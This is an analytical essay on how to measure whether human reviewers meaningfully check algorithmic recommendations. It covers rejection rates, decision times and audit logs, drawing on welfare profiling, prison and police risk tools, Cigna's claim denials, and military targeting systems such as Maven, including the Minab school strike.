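In the Polish and Catalan cases, officials rarely departed from a computer's output, and no judge had screened the cases first. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. The software scored their answers to 24 questions. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes. The counsellor who conducted the interview could change the result, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry data showing that counsellors did so in 0.58 percent of cases. A later study by the same researchers, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), also put the share below 4 percent.

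Accuracy cannot explain these low rates. The ministry tuned the scoring to put about 60 percent of people in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others, without ever estimating anyone's chances of finding work. There was no independent standard for a correct profile, so no one could calculate the machine's error rate or, from it, the lower bound on wrong approvals.

The counsellors' working conditions explain more. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska name as one reason counsellors were reluctant to make changes. The program also displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes. Counsellors had little time to disagree, too. In 2014 each was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes.

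But the counsellors had more influence than 0.58 percent suggests, because they chose which answers to enter. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for people whom employers would not hire without an address. Some staff chose answers that made the software produce the profile they wanted, so they had no need to override it. An intelligence analyst who can edit the data behind a recommendation can do the same. If the analyst removes a doubtful phone number from a suspect's file and the suspect's score drops below the cut-off, the analyst has stopped a bad recommendation, but the rejection rate stays the same.

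In Catalonia, prison staff use a program called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, harm themselves, become violent in prison or fail to return from leave. About a hundred "validators" decide whether the resulting risk level fits. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, a senior official in the prison service, as saying that the program and the validators agree "in 95% of cases, if not more". Pascual (2021), in the El País article *RisCanvi*, reports him as saying that staff change the result in only 1 percent of cases. Both figures come from remarks to journalists, not published statistics, and the first implies up to five times as many rejections as the second.

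Unlike the Polish profiles, RisCanvi's forecasts can turn out wrong, and they often do. An official evaluation from 2014 found that 43 percent of the former inmates who did not reoffend had been rated medium or high risk. The figures come from different years, but these errors far outnumber changes to 1 or even 5 percent of ratings. By the lower bound, reviewers must have left most of the wrong ratings unchanged.

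The program has changed since then but is still inaccurate. Catalonia commissioned an outside audit, Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024). Citing the audit, Martínez Cristóbal, who has studied how Spanish authorities use algorithms, reports that even the full version failed to flag about 72 percent of the inmates who went on to reoffend violently.

Validators may be paying attention even if they change few of RisCanvi's ratings. The computer scientist Carlos Castillo told Pascual that RisCanvi scores about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and that people who make the prediction from the same 43 items do about as well. A validator who changed many more ratings might only have replaced the program's errors with different ones. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo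 and colleagues, 2024) tested a machine-learning version of the tool and found that people predicted more accurately with its help, so some deference is reasonable.

No amount of checking can settle whether an inmate will reoffend, because that is not yet a fact when the validator decides. In targeting, the validator is judging whether a man already belongs to an armed group, which another intercept or a call to an informant may reveal. A rejection rate far below the error rate is therefore harder to excuse in targeting than in a prison, at least when there is time to check.

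### How pressure distorts the rate

Superiors' expectations can distort rejection rates. If a headquarters regards 5 percent as healthy and questions units that report much more or much less, the units will soon report about 5 percent. If a faulty data feed then raises the machine's error rate from 5 to 15 percent, they will still reject about 50 recommendations in every 1,000 and approve at least 100 of the 150 wrong ones. A quota for approved targets has a similar effect, but it only pushes rejection rates down.

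Approvers can also reach the expected rejection rate by rejecting only easy cases. Suppose a batch of 1,000 recommendations contains 100 wrong ones. Of these, 20 are obvious, because the person is already dead or the coordinates lie in the sea, and the other 80 are cases of mistaken identity. An approver who spots only the obvious ones has a rejection rate of 2 percent and makes no false rejections, but leaves all 80 misidentified people on the list. The reported check that a Lavender target was male would have produced rejections of this kind. They are correct and worth making, but a simple software filter could make them too.

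Resubmission can raise both the rejection rate and the number of wrong approvals. Suppose staff may resubmit a refused nomination up to twice, each time to a different officer, and each officer independently catches 80 percent of wrong nominations. Of 100 wrong nominations, officers approve 20 in the first round, 16 of the remaining 80 in the second, and about 13 of the remaining 64 in the third. The recorded rejection rate is 80 percent, or about 195 refusals in 244 submissions, but 49 of the 100 wrong nominations end up approved. To avoid being misled by the rate, an army has to count targets instead of submissions and link each new file to the earlier refusals.

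A change in the machine's cut-off is harder for outsiders to see. Software that scores people, as Lavender reportedly did, produces a target list only after someone sets the minimum score for inclusion. Suppose a strict cut-off produces 1,000 names, 5 percent of them wrong. The careful approver, with a catch rate of 80 percent and a false rejection rate of 2 percent, rejects 5.9 percent. Commanders then run short of targets and lower the cut-off, which adds 1,000 names, a quarter of them wrong. The whole list is now 15 percent wrong, and the same approver should reject 13.7 percent. If the rejection rate stays at 5.9 percent, the approvers have not adjusted to the worse list, and they have wrongly approved at least 9.1 percent of all recommendations.

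In 2015 the Polish ministry recalibrated its formula to place 70 percent of people in the middle profile, up from 60 percent. It expected the change to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed, but did not tell the public. A comparison of override rates before and after the change would have compared responses to two versions of the formula. A rejection rate should therefore be reported with the cut-off in force at the time and the date of every change to it.

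The most common distortion is that refusing takes more work than approving. An officer with an eight-hour shift and 90 files might need five minutes to approve a file and 25 minutes to refuse one, because a refusal requires a written explanation. Approving all 90 would take seven and a half hours. Refusing nine of them would add three hours, so the officer could not refuse one in ten and still finish the queue during the shift. An officer who intends to be strict might still end up approving doubtful files later in the day.

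Police in Spain use the VioGén system to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Officers changed about 5 percent of its risk ratings, according to an outside audit that Martínez Cristóbal cites. Each change required an additional report, which helped keep the rate low, as did overwork in the specialised units. The 5 percent covers only increases, because the rules did not let officers lower a rating, even when they knew the case well and thought the rating was too high.

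Martínez Cristóbal adds that blame, like paperwork, falls more heavily on officials who reject a recommendation. An official who wrongly contradicts the software is held solely responsible, while one who follows it can attribute the harm to the protocol or to statistical error. An army could even out the paperwork by requiring a written reason for approvals too, but that would slow everything down and might produce only stock phrases. The EDPS checklist also includes a maximum workload for each shift, which would help the officer with 90 files, provided the maximum allows time for refusals.

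### Breaking the rate down

A single rate for a whole army averages over people who work in different ways. In Poland, 49.3 percent of counsellors who profiled unemployed people had changed a profile at least once, so about half never had. Chance may explain part of this, since a counsellor who profiled 234 people and changed 0.58 percent of results on average would have roughly a one-in-four chance of making no changes. But many of the others probably never considered changing a profile. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* describes some clerks who treated the computer as the final decision-maker, some who used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some who adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. Adjusting profiles to match expectations raises the override rate but does not check the software's accuracy.

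Comparing approvers works best if the army assigns files to them at random, so that everyone faces about the same machine error rate. If that rate is 10 percent, and one officer rejects 0.2 percent of recommendations while another rejects 11.8 percent, the first wrongly approves at least 9.8 percent of the recommendations they handle, even though the two officers' average rejection rate is a reassuring 6 percent. The second officer may be excellent or may just be suspicious of everything. The comparison also requires enough files, because an officer whose long-run rejection rate is 2 percent has about a 36 percent chance of rejecting none of 50 files, but almost no chance of rejecting none of 500.

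Breaking down rejection rates by the machine's stated confidence can reveal wrong approvals that the overall rate hides. Suppose 800 recommendations carry high confidence and 5 percent of them are wrong, while 200 carry low confidence and 30 percent are wrong. Approvers refuse 10 percent of each group. The overall error and rejection rates are both 10 percent, so the lower bound on wrong approvals is zero. But the low-confidence group has 60 errors and 20 refusals, so approvers accepted at least 40 wrong recommendations. Equal rejection rates across the two groups are themselves a bad sign, because an approver who reads the evidence should refuse more often where the machine is wrong more often.

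A rejection rate that rises as the machine's confidence falls is limited evidence of substantive review. An officer who refuses every recommendation scored below 60 and approves the rest will show a steep rise without opening any files. Correct rejections of highly rated recommendations are stronger evidence, because the score gave the officer no reason to refuse.

Rejection rates can also be compared by workload. Suppose an officer refuses 8 percent of files on days with 30 files and 2 percent on days with 120. That is between two and three refusals a day in both cases, which suggests that the officer has time for about that many and approves the rest. But the error rate may really be lower on the busiest days, which often come at the start of a campaign, when forces strike targets that planners have studied for years. An army could test these explanations by randomly assigning files from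 the same day to officers with long and short queues. If the officers with long queues still refuse a much smaller share, better intelligence cannot be the reason.

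## Time spent per decision

If officers refuse fewer files when the queue is long, it is probably because they spend less time on each one. Targeting software can record that time to the second. Both critics and defenders of these systems already quote such figures, which mean little unless the source specifies which time was measured.

### What to time

Screen time, or dwell time, is the time from when a recommendation appears on the approver's screen to when the approver responds. The time from nomination to approval starts with the first proposal and ends with the final approval, including any nights and meetings when nobody was reading the file. Total working time is the number of minutes everyone in the chain spent on the case, added together.

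Suppose software nominates a warehouse as a target at 08:00 on Monday. An analyst works on it for three hours that afternoon. An intelligence officer spends ten minutes on the analyst's summary on Tuesday, and a legal adviser spends 15 minutes on it on Wednesday. At 08:00 on Thursday the commander opens the file and approves the strike after 40 seconds. The commander's screen time is 40 seconds, the total working time is just under three and a half hours, and the time from nomination to approval is 72 hours.

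The American joint air tasking cycle, which plans and coordinates aircraft and crews, has a lead time of 72 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) in *Beyond Targeting*. They believe software could shorten the cycle greatly, but that the necessary data is often in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. If software gathered that data, the cycle could shrink by many hours without anyone spending less time reading. The length of the cycle is therefore poor evidence of how careful the review is.

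### A limit in one direction

Suppose the evidence that a man belongs to an armed group consists of six pages of translated intercepts, about 1,800 words. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult, reading them takes seven and a half minutes. An officer who first saw the file 45 seconds before approving the recommendation cannot have read them all.

An officer who approves a recommendation too quickly to have read the evidence cannot have checked the evidence independently, but a longer time doesn't show that the officer did. An officer who kept the file open for 20 minutes may have read the intercepts twice, or may have read the summary and then taken a phone call.

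The minimum time needed to review a recommendation depends on the evidence. A drone feed of a launcher firing from an open field takes seconds to understand. An inspector has to decide which evidence could reveal the error, then find out how long a practised person needs to understand it. An army could measure this by timing experienced analysts as they read similar files and answer questions about the contents. The minimum would be the shortest time in which an analyst answered correctly.

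Screen times also put an upper bound on the share of errors that officers caught by reading the evidence. If officers decide 70 percent of files in less than the minimum time needed to read it, and errors are equally common in the remaining files, reading can have caught at most 30 percent of the errors. Officers may have stopped a few more by luck, or because the fault was obvious, such as coordinates in the sea.

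More time does not help an approver who ignores what the file contains. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) mentions reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. If the reporting is right, lack of time was probably not the commanders' problem, since a warning takes seconds to read.

### Seconds per target

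An American officer told Bloomberg about signing off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At 80 an hour, the officer has 45 seconds per target instead of 120. The officer may previously have spent the other 75 seconds copying coordinates from one program to another, in which case the officer checks as much as before. But the officer may also have spent them looking at a second image, in which case the officer now checks less.

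Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, gives some reason to suspect the latter. She told GZERO Media (2026) about an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is one person's experience, and accepting a possible target on a screen is very different from ordering a strike.

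Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour with Maven, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people, like the one in the Army's Maven exercises, shared these decisions and did nothing else, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each one. Probasco does not say that a cell of this size would make all the decisions. If 200 people shared them, the average would be 12 minutes.

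The same calculation works for any reported pace:

time per target = (length of the period × number of approvers at work) ÷ number of targets

In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn court declaration that American forces in the war with Iran had used Maven, with help from the chatbot Grok, to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Just Security. That is an average of one target every 173 seconds. The table applies the formula to this figure and to others, including Manson's estimate that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000.

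| Pace | Time per target with one approver | Time per target with 20 approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions in an hour (Army goal) | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 5,000 targets in a day (estimated capacity) | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours (first day in Iran) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours (Iran) | 173 seconds | 58 minutes |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days (Iran) | 253 seconds | 84 minutes |

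The number of approvers matters more than the tempo of a campaign, so the tempo cannot be used to work out how long anyone looked at a target. Over four days without sleep, one person approving all 2,000 targets would have had less than three minutes for each, while a hundred people dividing the targets among them would have had nearly five hours for each.

Other unknowns could raise or lower the estimate. If the same 20 people had to approve every target three times in sequence, they would have 19 minutes for each approval instead of 58. Reviewing rejected recommendations also takes time, so the average would fall further if staff reviewed 3,000 files to find 2,000 targets. But planners may have examined many of the targets long before the war began, when there was no hurry.

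Manson's estimate of 5,000 targets a day may describe only the software's output, because a system can "process" a target without a person looking at it. If people do review every target and the number of reviewers has stayed the same, each target gets a fifth of the time it got before, which would be alarming.

### Hours of earlier work

Defenders of these systems can argue that timing only the final approval is a mistake because it leaves out earlier human work. A commander who approves a target in 40 seconds may be relying on colleagues who spent all day on it. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour.

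In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, published a hypothetical case in which an Australian commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI system, with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff have spent 16 hours studying the target's movements and routines. The commander, who has never met those staff, has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds.

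The 16 hours could make this a substantive approval by the whole chain, but only if staff used some of that time to check whether the man is the person named in the file. By following him, they may learn where he sleeps and when his family is out without ever questioning his identity.

The article also proposes five scripted questions for the legal officer. An officer with only 30 seconds would have six seconds for each. One question is whether the target is lawful on the evidence held "independent of the AI". The officer can answer that in six seconds if someone has already done and recorded the verification.

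An army could confirm the defence with a record of working time for each target, excluding time spent building or testing the software. The record would have to show who worked on the target before the final approval, which raw evidence they examined, for how long, and what they concluded. It would also have to show that they had the power to reject the target and that the commander knew what they had checked.

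Such a record would be useful even if it didn't cover every strike. An independent inspector could randomly select 50 of the fastest approvals and ask to see the work behind each one. If 48 followed hours of relevant analysis, the short approval times would look reasonable, and the inspector could investigate the other two.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna is defending a similar practice in court. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the code for a test or treatment matches the code for the patient's diagnosis under Cigna's rules. If the codes do not match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who can accept the system's output by signing a denial of payment.

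In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal Cigna records, the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That amounts to about 100 hours of work across all the doctors. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or 0.2 seconds each.

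The records also listed one doctor with 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. Even if this doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, they would have spent an average of less than ten seconds on each claim. This upper limit depends only on the number of denials and the working time available, so it would hold even if the 1.2-second figure were wrong. The campaign totals from Iran can't be used to calculate a similar limit because they don't show how many targets any one person handled.

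Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed without seeing patient records. In one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. Cigna paid after an outside doctor read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary because it confirmed a deficiency.

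Cigna says the story was "riddled with factual errors". It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that 94 percent of the claims it screens are paid automatically. According to the company, the software merely matches codes, without algorithms or artificial intelligence, and doctors review the mismatches. It also says nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment. The low stakes are a fair reason to spend less time on each claim. The 94 percent figure is irrelevant because the dispute is about how doctors handle the remaining claims.

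In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit by patients, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors could review claims efficiently because they relied on coverage policies based on scientific literature. The military defence of quick sign-off also relies on earlier work, but Cigna's earlier work concerned vitamin D tests in general, not the individual patient. A doctor may well be able to compare two codes in about a second, but doing only that adds nothing because the software has already compared them.

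The judge, Dale Drozd, allowed part of the case to proceed in March 2025. The patients' health plans required a medical director to determine whether care was necessary. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He ruled only on whether the claims were plausible, and he dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine medical necessity but denied that it was an "algorithm".

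By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The court's earlier schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. Evidence at trial could establish how long the doctors took, which no comparable process has done for Lavender or Maven.

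### Minimum review times

A government could require a minimum time for each approval. US senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and nearly all would require some form of human control. Just Security points out that the bills don't settle how much time a reviewer needs. One bill, by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to additional human review, but a mistake the machine makes with high confidence might not get that review.

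The Cove proposes that a second person approve AI-recommended strikes above a certain level of risk, with each unit setting the maximum delay this may cause. The proposal limits review time but doesn't guarantee a minimum. A limit is understandable when a target may disappear, but a second approver with 20 seconds may only repeat the first one's mistake.

No single minimum review time suits every target. Five minutes would be far too long when a launcher is firing and too short for a recommendation based on 40 pages of intercepts. A workable rule would set different minimums for different kinds of evidence and allow exceptions for attacks in progress. The army would then have to count the exceptions, because a unit under pressure could classify nearly every target as urgent.

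Longer reviews take less time and staff than one might expect. One officer who used Lavender recalled spending 20 seconds on each name. At that rate, a single officer could review all 37,000 reported names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes a name, a team of 20 would need about 39 shifts, and a team of 100 would need about eight. Finding 100 qualified analysts in wartime is hard, and ten minutes may not be enough to verify a name. An army without enough analysts can also reduce the number of names on the list.

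A limit on the number of files per shift, which the EDPS checklist includes, is probably better than a minimum time for each file. With a limit of 48 files in eight hours, an officer has an average of ten minutes for each, and can spend one minute on an obvious case and half an hour on a difficult one. A fixed minimum would make the officer wait even when the case is obvious. Officers could still rush under a limit, so inspectors would need to look at how long individual decisions take.

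### Medians, short decisions and queues

Suppose an officer approves 100 files in a day, spending ten seconds on each of 90 files and half an hour on each of the rest. The average is more than three minutes, but the median, the time of the middle file when all are ranked by time, is ten seconds. A single extreme value can also distort the average. If the officer forgets to close one file and leaves it open for 14 hours overnight, the average rises by more than eight minutes and the median stays the same.

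The median can mislead too. An officer who spends ten minutes on each of 51 files and five seconds on each of another 49 has a median of ten minutes. An inspector should therefore also ask about the shortest decisions, such as how long the fastest tenth of approvals took, and what share fell below the minimum reading time. Only these short decisions permit a firm conclusion. Approvals and refusals need separate figures because time spent explaining refusals can make a careless reviewer look thorough.

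Comparing days with short and long queues can help show whether the time spent on each file depends on the evidence or on the workload. Suppose an officer spends six minutes per file on days with 20 files, and a minute and a half on days with 80. The total is two hours in both cases, which suggests that the officer has two hours for this work and divides that time among the files. If the time per file depended on the evidence, 80 similar files would take about eight hours, and some would have to wait until the next day.

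Evaluators can also compare the time spent on a decision with the length of the file. Reading 40 pages of evidence takes longer than reading two, so an officer who spends 40 seconds on each file is probably reading only the summary. Changes over months are harder to interpret. Officers get faster as they learn where to find the important evidence, but they may also be checking less of it.

### How time records go wrong

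The time a window stays open can include time when nobody is reading it. Software can pause the clock when the mouse and keyboard are still, but a person studying an aerial photograph may not touch either for several minutes. An officer who knows about the pause can also keep the clock running by scrolling without reading.

Forced countdowns can inflate recorded review times. If the program disables the approval button for 60 seconds after a file opens, an officer with 20 files can open them all at once, wait a minute, and then approve one every three seconds. The log will show at least 60 seconds for each file, although the whole batch took two minutes. A cluster of approvals just above the required minimum is a warning sign.

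Approving a list with a single click can also inflate the recorded time per decision. If the clock for each item starts when the list appears, a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds is recorded as spending ten seconds on each, or 500 seconds in total. Inspectors can detect this by comparing the sum of an officer's recorded times with the length of the shift. If the sum is longer, the officer had several items open at once, and the inspectors should divide the real time among them.

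Managers can also use time records to make people hurry. Debby Day, a doctor who decided more complex cases at Cigna, described this to the reporters of *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her ...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). A monthly spreadsheet gave each type of case a "handle time", which was four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said that this was the average time its doctors took, but Day and others understood it as a maximum. The reporters found a formula that reproduced the scores of 87 percent of the doctors:

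score = (number of cases × handle time) ÷ time worked

For four-minute cases, a score of 100 percent meant 120 decisions in an eight-hour day. To avoid risking her job, Day had to reach 70 percent, or 84 decisions, which left 5.7 minutes for each. If ten of the 84 needed 20 minutes, the others would get less than four minutes each. Day said she was slow because she checked the files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had recommended refusing a scan of the neck, when the injury was to the patient's hip and the scan was necessary.

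Cigna told Rucker and Armstrong that their formula might be inaccurate and that the company does not let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It also argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, because a denial takes more work. Another former Cigna doctor said a denial took less work, because nurses supplied text that a doctor could use to justify it. Doctors who fall behind can improve a score like this by choosing whichever decision is quicker.

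Staff may also respond by working unrecorded hours. Suppose a doctor takes eight minutes per case and decides 60 in an eight-hour day, for a score of 50 percent. If the doctor works two more hours in the evening without recording them, the total rises to 75 cases and the score to 62.5 percent. The recorded time per case falls from 8 minutes to 6.4, though the doctor is as careful as before. The record is even more misleading if an analyst spends an hour reading a target's file on paper and then opens it on the screen for a few seconds.

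## Records of the evidence consulted

A 40-second approval looks better if the officer spent that time on the one intercept that identifies the target than if the officer never opened it. An audit log, an automatic, time-stamped record of what the program displayed and what the user opened and decided, can show which happened. Much software already keeps a log for security, but that log may hold little more than names and login times. A Maven user can go from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks, according to a New Yorker report cited in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), so a log of clicks alone could contain only four lines for a strike.

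### One approval, field by field

Suppose software labels a warehouse an ammunition store and recommends a strike on it. The program first shows the duty officer the raw evidence without the label and asks for a judgment, then reveals the recommendation. The officer approves, and a missile hits the warehouse at noon. A week later, reporters find that the building was a food depot. The table shows what a good log might contain.

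| Field | Entry | What an investigator could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and software version | "Ammunition store", confidence 0.91; version 4.2, installed three days earlier | The label came from the software. Other recommendations from version 4.2 may have the same fault. |
| Evidence available, with dates | Two intercepts (last week), an informant's report (14 months old), a satellite image (three years old) | The only picture of the building was three years old. |
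| Items opened before the output appeared | 10:02:05: satellite image, 40 seconds | The officer did not open the intercepts or the informant's report. |
| Judgment before the output appeared | 10:02:48: "unclear" | The image alone did not convince the officer. |
| Items opened afterwards | 10:02:50: software's summary, 30 seconds | The officer still did not open the intercepts or the report. |
| Warnings displayed | 10:03:20: "Imagery over 12 months old, verify before use"; dismissed after two seconds | The officer had a chance to stop and look for a newer image. |
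| Decision | 10:03:25: approved | The officer went from "unclear" to approval in 37 seconds. |
| Reason | "Consistent with military storage" | The same sentence appears in 212 of the officer's last 240 approvals. |
| Later changes | 16:30: "age of imagery noted and accepted" added to the reason | Someone added this after the strike. |

No single entry proves much, but together they are strong evidence against the officer. Between recording "unclear" and recording "approved", the officer looked only at the software's own summary. Unless a colleague phoned with new information, that summary changed the officer's mind. The investigator can then read the two intercepts. If they mention deliveries of flour, the officer could have caught the error by opening them. If they mention ammunition, the officer was careless but would probably have approved the strike anyway.

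The software version matters because military software now changes quickly. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. A model that summarised a file in March may no longer be in use by June. To reproduce a recommendation, investigators would need the old version and a copy of the data as it stood when the recommendation was made.

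Each piece of evidence needs at least two dates, one for when someone collected it and one for when someone last checked it. If a database shows only the date of the last check, an image from 2013 can look current because an analyst glanced at the entry in 2024.

Few systems are likely to record the officer's judgment before showing the software's output, because doing so takes time. Yet this field best separates the two. Suppose an officer's first judgment differs from the software's output in 40 of 200 files, and later evidence shows that the software was right in 30 of them and wrong in 10. An officer who rechecks the evidence should switch to the software's answer in most of the 30 and few of the 10. An officer who switches in 29 of the 30 and 9 of the 10 is probably relying on the label rather than the evidence. The first judgment isn't fully independent, though, because the officer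 knows the software flagged the file. An officer in a hurry can also enter "unclear" every time.

### Displayed, opened, read and used

A log can show that the program displayed a document and that the officer opened it, but not that the officer read it. Even a document logged as displayed may not have been fully visible. For example, an officer who never scrolled down a long page would not have seen a warning at the bottom.

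An officer may also read evidence without using it. For example, they may read both intercepts, notice the flour, and approve the strike anyway because the confidence score is 0.91. Evidence is used if different evidence would have changed the decision. This is the test for substantive approval, and no log can record it. An army could track officers' eyes or quiz them on a file's contents after they decide, which would help show whether they had read the file but not whether its contents affected their decision.

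A record that no one opened a document supports a firmer conclusion than a record that someone did. If the intercepts exist only inside the program and no one in the approval chain opened them, then no one in the chain checked them. Investigators first have to rule out other ways they could have seen the intercepts, such as on a printout or a colleague's screen.

Unopened documents limit how many errors a unit can catch, as do decisions made too quickly for reading. If analysts open the raw intercepts in a random 30 percent of files, they can catch at most about 30 percent of the errors visible only there. An authorising officer who opens the intercepts in a different 10 percent of files raises the limit to 40 percent. If the officer opens them only in files where the analyst already has, the officer may notice something the analyst misread, but the limit stays at 30 percent because the other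 70 percent of files still go forward with their intercepts unopened.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the same compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school.

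In a letter of 13 July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited press reports that an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the military's authoritative target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the site's target coding still labelled the school building as military when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the site to Central Command.

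Three people told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date, and two of them attributed this to "expediency". Yuan (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese summary of CNN's report, adds that both of the military's target databases carried notices that users must update the information before relying on it. Under pressure from the Pentagon to produce targets quickly, staff first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. Many lower-priority entries, including the school's, remained unchanged.

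Sources disagree about whether AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on former officials and people familiar with the campaign. Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the internal review, later said that Maven had included the site among its recommendations for the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter that relays Bloomberg's findings, says that some of these staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, which it did not do. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

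These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct an entry, software turned the entry into a recommendation, and other people approved it. The Pentagon has not publicly attributed the strike to an AI error or any other cause. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a report in April, and Central Command was still holding it in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. By 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a publication date.

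### What a log could settle

A complete log could show whether Maven proposed the site or displayed a target that planners had already put on a list. Senator Kaine (2026), who asked the Pentagon about "preselected lists of targets", wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated" after the analyst raised concerns. A log going back to 2019 would show who revalidated the school each time and which images they opened. It would also show whether anyone did target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. American doctrine makes vetting optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command initiated it for this site, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

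The warnings are the most important entries, because published accounts don't establish what form they took. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts embedded in the platform that staff used to develop targets, while Common Dreams describes messages that senior officials received about the target list. Both relay CNN's reporting. A commander may have dismissed a warning about this building, waived a general caution covering hundreds of sites, or received the list after staff had cleared the alerts. These are different mistakes, and a log would show which one occurred and who made it.

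But the analyst's note of 2019 might not appear in the log. A field for "evidence available" normally lists what the program can reach, and the program could not reach the tool that held the note. An officer could have opened every item in the school's file and read each one slowly, and the log would show a careful approval even though it was based on old information. To expose that problem, the log would have to record which databases the program searched and which it could not search. An investigator would then know where to look for evidence that the approvers never had.

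A log also cannot show whether the commanders' haste was justified. They might argue that launchers threatened American troops and had to come first. That would explain why staff had not updated the school's entry by 28 February, but not why a site with an out-of-date entry stayed on the first day's list. Commanders may want to hit some fixed sites in the first hours, before the enemy can react. If that was the reason, the log should contain a sentence from a named commander accepting the risk for that site.

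If CNN's sources are right, the people who approved the list did so knowing that much of the evidence was old. In that case, their approval was not a substantive check on whether the site was still military, regardless of Maven's role.

The Pentagon may not hold even the first field of such a log for many of its strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson told investigators in March that the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. Yet three months later the Pentagon's AI chief told a court how many targets Maven had helped to strike in four days. The spokesperson may have been mistaken, or the military may count how much its forces use Maven without recording which recommendation led to which strike, and such totals are not enough to investigate a death.

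### What the rules require

Just Security compares US Senate bills from 2026 that proposed record-keeping rules. Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records relating to targeting decisions. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI. Adam Schiff's would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, distinguish human actions from machine actions, and set up repositories for incidents and system failures.

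Kelly's "records relating to targeting decisions" could mean the full log in the table or a single line with a name and a time. Just Security finds that the bills give comparatively little guidance on which records the military must keep to reconstruct a decision. The bills also focus on technical failures, and few would require reports on human failures such as overreliance. The officer who approved the warehouse might never appear in an incident report, because the software worked as designed apart from one wrong label.

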